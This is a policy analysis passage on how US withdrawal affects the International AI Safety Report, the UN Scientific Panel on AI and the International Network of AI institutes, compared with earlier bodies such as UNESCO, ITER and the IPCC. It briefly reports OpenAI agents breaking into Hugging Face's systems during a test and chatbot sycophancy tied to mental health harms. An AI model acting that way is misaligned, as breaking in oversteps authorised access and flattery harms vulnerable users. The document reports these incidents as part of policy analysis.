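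| Who pays? | The UK government | Named donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Member governments |
| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | None of its own | Some members, through voluntary agreements with developers |
| US government position | Nominated an adviser in 2025, declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against the appointments | Founded it and still takes part |

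### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report because governments at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Its secretariat sits in Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a press release for the report, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, helps to run it. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel, leads the writers. They decide what goes into the report and don't recommend policies.

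A government backs the report by nominating one person to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the text. In January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The American nominee was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed all of these countries, including China, except the United States. Bengio puts the number of countries at 29, but the change is easy to miss because the report refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

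The Trump administration did not immediately leave the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025, the report's list of advisers still included Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. In November, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) still counted 30 countries. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request to explain the decision.

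So the United States did withhold its support, but its reason is unclear. Officials may have been avoiding international projects, since the country had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, but they endorsed the New Delhi declaration later in February. They probably found it easier to accept a declaration that does not contain the word "risk" than a long report on the risks of products that come mostly from American companies. Backing the report would have committed them to little, because it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

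American researchers stayed involved. US universities and research organisations employed ten of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition and nine of its 24 senior advisers. They had employed 13 of the 30 writers the year before, but the decline may have nothing to do with the government. The 2026 edition no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, so it needed different writers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI joined the reviewers in 2026, when the US government withdrew.

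The report has also influenced lawmakers in California and China. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy specialists noted that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw on the report, and that its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. California passed its rules in 2025, when the US government still backed the report, so this example can't show whether the 2026 edition will have as much influence.

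The International AI Safety Report depends more on evidence from American companies than on the American government's backing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Much of the evidence that government-linked hackers use AI also comes from companies' security teams. Government backing for the report would not make up for the loss of this evidence if the companies stopped publishing it.

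### The UN Panel's members and first report

Guterres recommended the 40 members after a search across 140 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them over American opposition. They come from all five UN regions.

Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN's AI Panel. Tony Oweke represented a group of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that this group wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its members work mainly for American ones. These members can explain how developers work, but their presence makes it harder to convince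 sceptics that the Panel is independent.

Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence, because UN agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. They were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat and preferred a group drawn from many agencies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the secretariat ended up in that office anyway. Governments also could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel, so they settled for a vague resolution.

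The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. United Nations (2026) promises a comprehensive report in 2027. The Panel's central argument is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio made a stronger claim, reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users. The Panel also documents links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

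The International AI Safety Report makes a similar argument about evidence, but also warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. The specialists at the July meeting saw the two reports as a sign that different forums were converging on the same risks. They may be right, but Bengio leads both groups, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two teams were unconnected.

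The co-chairs' decision not to recommend policies probably makes the Panel less of a target, but it can't make the choice of subjects neutral. McNeil argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is itself political. He also describes a UN-run Global AI Fund as the Panel's "proposed response" to countries' dependence on foreign technology, which comes close to a recommendation.

The Panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports, though Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Panel presented a brief in September, which is fast for a UN body. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the brief defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably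 direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. But outsiders know which models took part because OpenAI identified them, and the US government's opposition to the Panel did not affect that disclosure.

### Has the UN Panel shown that it is independent?

Tucker and colleagues, at Umeå University in Sweden, distinguish the Panel's independence from companies from its independence from governments, and they find too little information about either. They don't claim that anyone has captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so they are not hostile to the idea.

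Their most convincing complaint is about money and conflicts of interest. The Panel names its donors but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it has not published its members' financial interests. Other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel could adopt any of these systems without changing its mandate.

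The critics also object to how the Panel handles disagreement. The Panel is required to document where scientists differ, but it mostly presents a broad consensus and adds that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell which points members disputed. Forty experts from different fields and regions must have disagreed about something important, and a government deciding how much to spend on a risk would want to know about that disagreement.

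The Panel also relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this. That request is reasonable, but better disclosure would solve only part of the problem, because a panel with no access to unreleased models must use what developers publish or wait for outsiders to test the models.

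Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of systems already in use, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. This criticism is harder to judge, because the emphasis could also follow from a careful reading of the evidence. McNeil agrees that the Panel's claims to independence need "further substantiation". The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* calls the Panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already do the same work.

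The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms, though it partly anticipated them by naming its donors and admitting that members did not agree on everything. The critics want it to publish meeting summaries, describe how it reaches conclusions and set rules for when members must step aside. American endorsement would not resolve any of these concerns, and it might make the Panel look less independent because many of the companies it assesses are American.

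### The International Network

The US AI Safety Institute founded the International Network in November 2024. All ten original members still belong. AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. At a UN event in Geneva the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI.

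Several members have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became CAISI that June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. The Network changed its name in December and presented the change as a "re-focus", according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). American pressure can't fully explain the new names, though they suit the Trump administration, because Britain acted first. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still have "safety" in their names.

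At the December meeting, the UK also became the Network's coordinator, so the United States no longer leads the group, though it remains an active member. NIST says CAISI's aims in the Network include countering authoritarian influence. An administration that wants American methods to spread has a good reason to stay, because the shared guidance draws heavily on American work.

The members have written guidance and also tested models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a document. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and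 Kiswahili. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy, and both people and an AI system judged the answers. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI system's judgments did not always match those of the human reviewers.

The institutes did not need anyone's permission to download these open-weight models. The exercises were useful because a person who asks a dangerous question in Kiswahili should get the same refusal as one who asks in English. But open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so such tests can miss dangers that first appear in more capable models.

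The Network has since concentrated on making separate tests comparable. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they use different settings or mark the answers differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside testers guidance on these choices. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Without it, testers may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something because they asked it badly.

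Members have also published their own answers to some open questions. Canada's institute argues that testers should be as transparent as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. France's institute says that institutes with little money should first ask what decision a test will inform and what results would change that decision. This advice matters for smaller members, which have fewer staff and may have less access to frontier models than Britain does.

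### Washington's control over access

AISI is the best-funded government body that tests frontier models, and it normally receives them before release under voluntary agreements. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations, and AISI was not among the testers. AISI had not previously missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

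Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* said this was the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" because the companies are American. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

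The official also said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible precaution if a model can find software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. But a delay means that fewer people look for faults in the model before its public release. British testers might find a fault that the Americans missed, and that discovery would benefit Americans too.

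The US had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Most countries can't rely on a summit like this to restore their access.

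Narayan avoided promising that the access would last, warning in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The September request was informal, unlike the June export order, and Anthropic appears to have complied. So Washington can interrupt foreign testing without passing a law or giving public notice. AISI coordinates the Network and has better relationships with developers than most other members, so the others would probably struggle even more to resist a similar request.

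### What each body would miss most

According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July meeting, the specialists there agreed that American engagement would make progress more likely in any multilateral forum. But each of these three bodies would benefit most from a different kind of engagement.

The International AI Safety Report depends more on American scientists than on the US government's endorsement. Nearly a third of its writers work at American institutions, and they would be hard to replace quickly because so much of the field's research takes place in the United States. The government's endorsement gave the report one more adviser and a little more prestige. The writers have managed without it, though Bengio would prefer to have it because he thinks a wider consensus is better.

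The UN Panel would gain most from government endorsement. It exists to give all 193 member states the same evidence, but the government with the most power over frontier developers opposes it. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The Panel's findings will be easier to dismiss in Washington if officials see it as part of such a scheme. American support would give the Panel more influence in Washington, but it wouldn't make the findings more accurate. To persuade sceptical scientists, the Panel would do better to publish its members' interests and explain where they disagree.

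Without US backing, the International Network's greatest loss would be access to American models. Losing CAISI's expertise would also be serious, but the other members already have its published guidance and could continue to develop it. They could also keep testing open-weight models. They have no substitute for early access to the best closed models, which they need if they are to recommend delaying a release.

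## What happened to earlier scientific bodies when a major state stayed out?

The United States has at different times left a Cold War research institute, UNESCO, the ITER fusion project and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). All four continued without it. It later rejoined the first three, but has since decided to leave UNESCO again. The IPCC is still preparing its first assessment without the US government. These cases suggest that an AI panel would survive a US boycott. They are a poorer guide to how much such a panel would know, because none of the four relied on private companies for its most important evidence.

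### An East-West institute that kept its American members

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from the Western and Eastern blocs could work together on non-military problems such as energy, the environment and health. Its members are scientific organisations, and the original American member was the National Academy of Sciences. But governments provided most of the budget, which left the institute exposed to politics.

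Early in Ronald Reagan's first term, his administration cancelled the regular American contribution of $2.3 million and withdrew the National Academy. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows noted that the Soviet Union paid the same amount, and that Reagan also persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. Losing the Americans threatened the institute's purpose as well as its budget, since it existed to bring the two sides together.

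According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, US government funding for the institute ended in 1983. The Academy, a private learned society, took over the American membership and raised private money for it over the next decade. American scientists therefore kept their place while their government was absent, but Meadows, writing about five years into the dispute, described an institute struggling to continue.

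The best evidence that IIASA's work remained useful is the US government's own assessment. In December 1989 President George H. W. Bush determined that the institute still did useful scientific work and merited American support, according to a record on Grantome, a database of research grants. Another Grantome record shows that the determination also called for the institute to redirect its research towards American concerns, especially global environmental change. The US committee for IIASA helped develop a ten-year plan, which the institute's council adopted in June 1991. The US government resumed full funding in 1992.

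The United States stayed away for years and still had a say in the research agenda when it returned. That may have been easier than usual, because the Cold War was ending and many other governments were also becoming interested in the global environment. The National Academies took over the U.S. membership again in 2003. According to the National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*, the committee's duties include ensuring that the institute's research agenda reflects American interests.

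### UNESCO and its three American departures

The United States helped found UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, in 1945. It has since decided to leave three times.

The Reagan administration announced the first US withdrawal from UNESCO in 1983, complaining of mismanagement and uncontrolled spending, and the United States left the following year. UNESCO cut its budget and overhauled its hiring. When President George W. Bush announced in 2002 that the United States would return, he said the organisation had reformed. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) presents this as a case in which a powerful state used its exit to win reforms and then rejoined a stronger body.

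Reform can't be the whole explanation, because the United States stayed away for almost two decades. A later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), adds that Bush wanted international support for the Iraq war and the "war on terror".

The second US departure from UNESCO began when the United States and Israel stopped paying the agency after its members admitted Palestine in 2011, according to The Republic's *US says it’s leaving UN cultural agency UNESCO again*. The United States remained a member without paying until 2018, when it left, citing anti-Israel bias among other complaints. It returned in 2023 under President Biden. By then UNESCO's management and finances had improved, and the Biden administration did not want to leave China with more influence over global standards.

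On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO for the third time. A State Department spokesperson accused the agency of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" (Michigan Public, 2025). The withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026 (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025).

UNESCO had prepared for the American withdrawal. The American share of its budget had fallen to 8%, compared with about 40% at some other UN agencies, and voluntary contributions from governments and private donors had doubled since 2018. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said she planned no layoffs, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Washington announces withdrawal from UNESCO*, though she had an incentive to sound confident. The loss is still considerable. Smithsonian Magazine put the expected American contribution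 for 2025 at $75 million. But other governments evidently thought the agency worth paying for while the United States was absent or in arrears.

IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes UNESCO as protecting itself from "America risk". This protection probably also reduces what the United States can gain by leaving. The US departure in 1984 gave UNESCO a strong reason to reform, but an organisation that expects the Americans to leave whenever the presidency changes hands will be more inclined to find other donors than to make concessions.

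### A smaller fusion reactor

ITER is an international project to build a reactor that can demonstrate nuclear fusion as an energy source. The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia designed it together during the 1990s. By 1998, when the engineering design was nearly complete, the projected cost had risen above $8 billion, and members of both houses of Congress doubted that the country should continue. The United States withdrew that year over the project's cost and management, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). Some accounts date the withdrawal to 1999, probably because American researchers stayed in ITER's technology projects until the middle of that year.

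The remaining ITER partners continued the project with lower scientific and engineering goals, but kept the overall aim of learning enough to build a prototype power plant. In January 2000 they agreed on an outline design that would halve the cost to about $4 billion, as Physics Today's *Remaining ITER Partners Settle on an Outline Design* (2000) reported. They finished planning the new design in mid-2001, and Canada offered a site near Toronto.

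The American departure does not account for all of this. According to a history from the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, several of the participating countries had financial difficulties, and ITER's council had already decided to look for savings. The partners might well have chosen a smaller reactor even if the United States had stayed. But its departure left three partners to share the bill, which must have strengthened the case for a cheaper design.

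On 30 January 2003 the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that the country would rejoin the ITER negotiations. The leading Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee had urged the government to reconsider, warning that it might otherwise lose the chance to join as a partner. China and South Korea also joined the project around then, and India followed in 2005. The United States returned to a cheaper design, with more countries sharing the cost. It now contributes about 9% of construction costs and gets access to all of the technology, according to US ITER's *Project History*.

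The savings did not last. Early projections put the construction cost at $10 billion in adjusted dollars. Delays added $5.2 billion in 2016 and another $5.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*, and the reactor will not be fully operational until 2039. The United States was a full partner throughout this period, so its membership did not solve the problems it had cited as reasons for leaving.

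### The climate panel without its largest donor

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research for the world's governments. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair of the panel, traces its creation in 1988 to an agreement between Reagan and Thatcher, who had both withdrawn their countries from IIASA a few years before. The United States has since provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel, or roughly $67 million, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. That is more than four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor.

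American officials stopped taking part in the panel's work well before the United States said it was leaving. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary meeting for the first time in the panel's history, and it missed another that October. NASA ended a contract for the support staff of the working group on reducing emissions and abolished the post of chief scientist, whose holder co-chaired that group. The US government nominated no authors for the next assessment and paid nothing to the panel in 2025.

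President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on 7 January 2026, in a memorandum covering 66 international bodies. The panel has no formal procedure for leaving. The next day, the IPCC said in a statement that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, and that work on its reports would continue. A future American president could therefore send a delegation to the next meeting without rejoining.

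American scientists are still involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions across the three main reports, all of whom joined through non-government channels. Governments of richer countries normally pay their authors' travel costs, so a group of American universities is raising money to cover the Americans' travel, and several foundations are also helping. The American Academy rescued the IIASA membership in a similar way.

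The panel previously lost American money in 2017, when the first Trump administration cut the US contribution. Other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying. Replacing the money may be harder this time. At its October 2025 meeting, the panel warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions generally and asked members to increase theirs if they could.

The United States has also given up its say in the summary for policymakers, the short version of each report that governments are most likely to read. American officials used to help review and approve it, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. Their absence might make it easier for the other governments to agree, but it also gives an American administration that dislikes the findings a simple reason to ignore them. The effect on the panel's authority won't be clear until the new reports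 come out.

### How typical are these cases?

Four examples from one country could easily mislead, but there is also research on hundreds of organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and organisations' own records for departures and found 488 since 1914, about four-fifths of them withdrawals and the rest suspensions. Countries made 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. That count stops before Trump's second term, but they point out that only a handful of the 66 bodies on his withdrawal list are formal intergovernmental organisations, whereas the United States belongs to about 90.

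They argue that withdrawal is usually a last attempt at bargaining. A state is more likely to leave when its preferences have diverged from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less leverage later. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would quit the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself and then stayed. Nationalism and populism are not consistently linked to withdrawal.

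This explanation only partly fits the American position on the UN's AI bodies. The United States was an outlier in the vote on the Panel's members, but it is hardly a declining power in AI, and it has not offered to take part in exchange for a specific reform.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 to find out whether the departure of members causes an organisation to end. They used a survival model, which estimates how much an event raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending in a particular year. They counted an organisation as having ended if it dropped below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting, but not if another body replaced or absorbed it. By that definition, 136 of the organisations ended.

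An ordinary withdrawal had no statistically detectable effect on an organization's survival, and neither did several at once. The estimated effect of a founding member's exit was a roughly fivefold increase in the risk that the organization would end the following year. However, a founder's exit and the organization's end sometimes have the same cause. For instance, founders left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

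By contrast, organisations that lost an economically powerful state appeared less likely to die. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimated effect is so large that it implies almost no risk of death, which usually happens when the data contain no deaths immediately after a departure. The result shows that organisations rarely collapse within a year of losing such a member, but it doesn't show that the loss is good for them. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful state died. A further test found a somewhat higher risk when the departing state never came back, although that result was only borderline significant.

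The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and reorganised, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, but the United States did not return. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore, no longer existed by 1997, after Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. A body that gives technical help can shrink and carry on, but a producers' group has little purpose once its members no longer account for enough of the production.

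The paper states that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 ceased to exist, but elsewhere it lists the International Tin Council as one that did so after an American exit. The council, a commodity body, ended in 1990 after new technology and oversupply had driven down the price of tin.

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) looked instead at what helps an organisation survive. They cite a count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of the 561 international organisations created since 1815 (39%) had ceased to exist. This is a higher proportion than von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found, partly because many of the 218 had successors.

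Debre and Dijkstra studied a sample of 150 organisations. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had merged into another body. Staff size mattered most for survival. In the data since 1945, organisations with more than 50 permanent employees had about a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones did. Wars between members, economic decline and the distribution of power among members made no clear difference. Nor did treaty clauses designed to make an organisation more flexible.

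Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist, including the League of Nations and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a computing body that could not keep up with a rapidly changing field or with competition from UNESCO. The Bureau's failure is a discouraging precedent for any new organisation meant to deal with AI.

The effect of staff size may be exaggerated. Records for defunct organisations are often incomplete, and Debre and Dijkstra classified a body as small when they found no evidence of a sizeable secretariat. Governments also give more staff to organisations they already value. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that the relationship they found may not be causal.

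Both studies also measure survival, and an organisation can survive for decades while achieving almost nothing. They cover formal organisations of states. UNESCO is clearly one, but IIASA's members are scientific bodies, and ITER was still a design project when the United States left.

### When the United States comes back

About half of the states that withdraw eventually return, according to the 2026 brief, though the 2024 study puts the figure at 40%. The United States had rejoined six of the 12 organisations in that study. In the cases above, it has always returned under a different president from the one in office when it left.

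| Body | US left or stopped paying | US returned | Approximate time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA | 1983, under Reagan | 1992, under George H. W. Bush | 9 years |
| UNESCO | 1984, under Reagan | 2003, under George W. Bush | 19 years |
| ITER | 1998, under Clinton | 2003, under George W. Bush | 5 years |
| UNESCO | 2018, under Trump | 2023, under Biden | 5 years |

The United States sometimes returned under a new president from the same party, as it did at IIASA. It did not rejoin UNESCO during Bill Clinton's eight years in office, so a change of party did not guarantee a quick return.

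Five years is a short absence from an agency that protects historic sites, but a very long one in AI. At the pace the UN Panel estimates, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would double eight to 15 times in that period.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

An AI panel could probably replace American money, as IIASA did with private donors and UNESCO did with other governments. The UN Panel already runs on donations. An AI panel could probably keep American scientists too, since they have continued to write for the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report after their government withdrew its support.

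The statistics are less reassuring, because all the AI bodies are young and Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations are most likely to fail in their first few decades. The finding about founding members is more worrying for the International Network than for the UN Panel, because the United States founded the Network and its departure might lead other members to question whether the group still has a purpose.

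An American return to the UN Panel would also be harder to negotiate than the return to IIASA. At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. A government that rejoins gets those powers back. Governments have much less control over the UN Panel, so the United States has less to gain from rejoining, and the Panel could not easily offer to redirect its research towards American concerns.

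The biggest difference is that the IPCC works from published research, much of it based on measurements that many countries can make for themselves. Even so, the panel still depends partly on governments. In 2025, the United States failed to report its national emissions. Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get "pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide figures using American energy data. Emissions from farming, land use and other gases are far harder to estimate, and there is no guarantee that the White House will keep publishing the energy data.

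An AI panel starts in a worse position. Companies fund much of the research on AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this skews the research towards commercial uses and away from the effects on society. The most important facts about a new model, such as what it can do without its safeguards, may be only in the developer's private test results. Nobody can reconstruct those results from public records the way Andrew's colleagues can estimate a country's emissions.

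The pace of AI makes this harder. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, which gives independent researchers time to publish and check one another's work. The UN Panel reports every year, and a developer may already have replaced a model by the time outside scientists have studied it thoroughly.

ITER is a closer comparison than the IPCC in one respect, because the United States supplied technical expertise as well as money. The other partners could manage without the United States because they had their own fusion researchers and were willing to build a smaller machine. An AI panel can likewise study older or open models instead, but testing those cannot show whether the newest American model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

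## What happened to earlier treaties when a major state stayed out?

Treaties have often worked without a major state, but mostly when that state did little of what the treaty governed or had its own reasons to follow the rules. Results varied widely across six agreements, all of which asked governments to limit or standardise something. Absence is a more serious problem for such agreements than it was for the scientific bodies, because a limit on emissions or weapons doesn't bind a state that never accepted it, whereas a panel can still finish its report without the United States.

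### Reserved seats at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, spreads civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its founders tried to keep the most capable states in the agency by reserving seats for them on its Board of Governors. Every member has a seat in its larger governing body, the General Conference.

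Each year the outgoing Board designates the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. The original rule gave seats to the five most advanced members worldwide. It also divided the world into eight areas and gave a seat to the most advanced member in each area that none of the five represented. In 1957 the five were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the regional seats went to Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. Three more designated seats went to other suppliers of materials or technical help, and the General Conference elected the remaining ten of the 23 members.

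*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to reconstruct the negotiations that produced the rule. The United States sent the Soviet Union a draft in July 1955, and 12 countries worked on the text in Washington the following year. Belgium, which produced uranium, argued that producers deserved automatic seats because the agency could not exist without them. Many others disliked the idea. Burma feared a "monopoly", Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be advanced to prove it, and India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before. Israel complained that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

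The critics accepted the compromise, but the dispute over seats on the Board has continued. In 1957 Africa and the Middle East won only one of the ten elected seats, and the General Conference elected no African country in 1961 or 1962. Britain's remedy was to let Ghana and Tunisia attend the Board without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". In 1999 the members agreed to enlarge the Board from 35 to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

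When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a designated seat for it, although it had been deadlocked for seven years over seats for Africa and Asia. The agency had managed without China until then, partly because China had nuclear weapons but no civil power reactors. China's easy admission to the Board suggests that a rule based on capability makes it simpler to admit a powerful latecomer but causes resentment among everyone else.

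A state with a reserved seat can still stay away. The United States suspended its participation for several months from September 1982, after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and still had its seat when it returned.

An AI body that copied the rule would have to decide what "most advanced" means. In 1988, an IAEA working group considered six ways to allocate seats, including by population, nuclear power capacity and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s, a group of experts found a fair amount of agreement on the criteria but none on how to weight them. The same difficulty would arise with AI because a country's share of the world's computing power can differ greatly from its share of notable models.

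### A nuclear treaty without France and China

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids everyone else to acquire them. The other members must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, but it could without France and China. Both stayed out until 1992.

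France and China were two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, but they had only 1% to 2% of the world's warheads around 1990. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also required less of them than of a country such as West Germany or Japan, because they could have joined and kept their weapons. By staying out, they mainly avoided the duty not to help others build a bomb.

France said in 1968 that it would behave as though it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It largely did, though in the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for extracting plutonium, and the deals collapsed under American pressure. China's record was worse. American officials concluded that it had helped Pakistan with a weapon design in the early 1980s, which the treaty prohibits.

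Nuclear weapons still spread more slowly than many people had feared. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. By 1992, only Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, beyond the five recognized nuclear powers, had built a bomb or the means to assemble one quickly, and South Africa had dismantled its weapons. None of the four belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while developing that capability. The absence of states that wanted a first bomb therefore did more damage than the absence of France and China.

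### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters did not want a few countries to accept limits while large users carried on as before. UNEP's *Article 16* therefore provided that the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together they represented at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Enough of them ratified in time to meet both conditions. The United States ratified early, and the treaty could hardly have taken effect then without it, because it was one of the largest consumers.

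The protocol also discouraged states from staying out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later restricted trade in products that contained them. FCDO (1990), the British government's printed copy of the treaty, defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, however, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A company's CFC sales to a non-member therefore counted against its country's allowance, which gave its government a reason to stop them.

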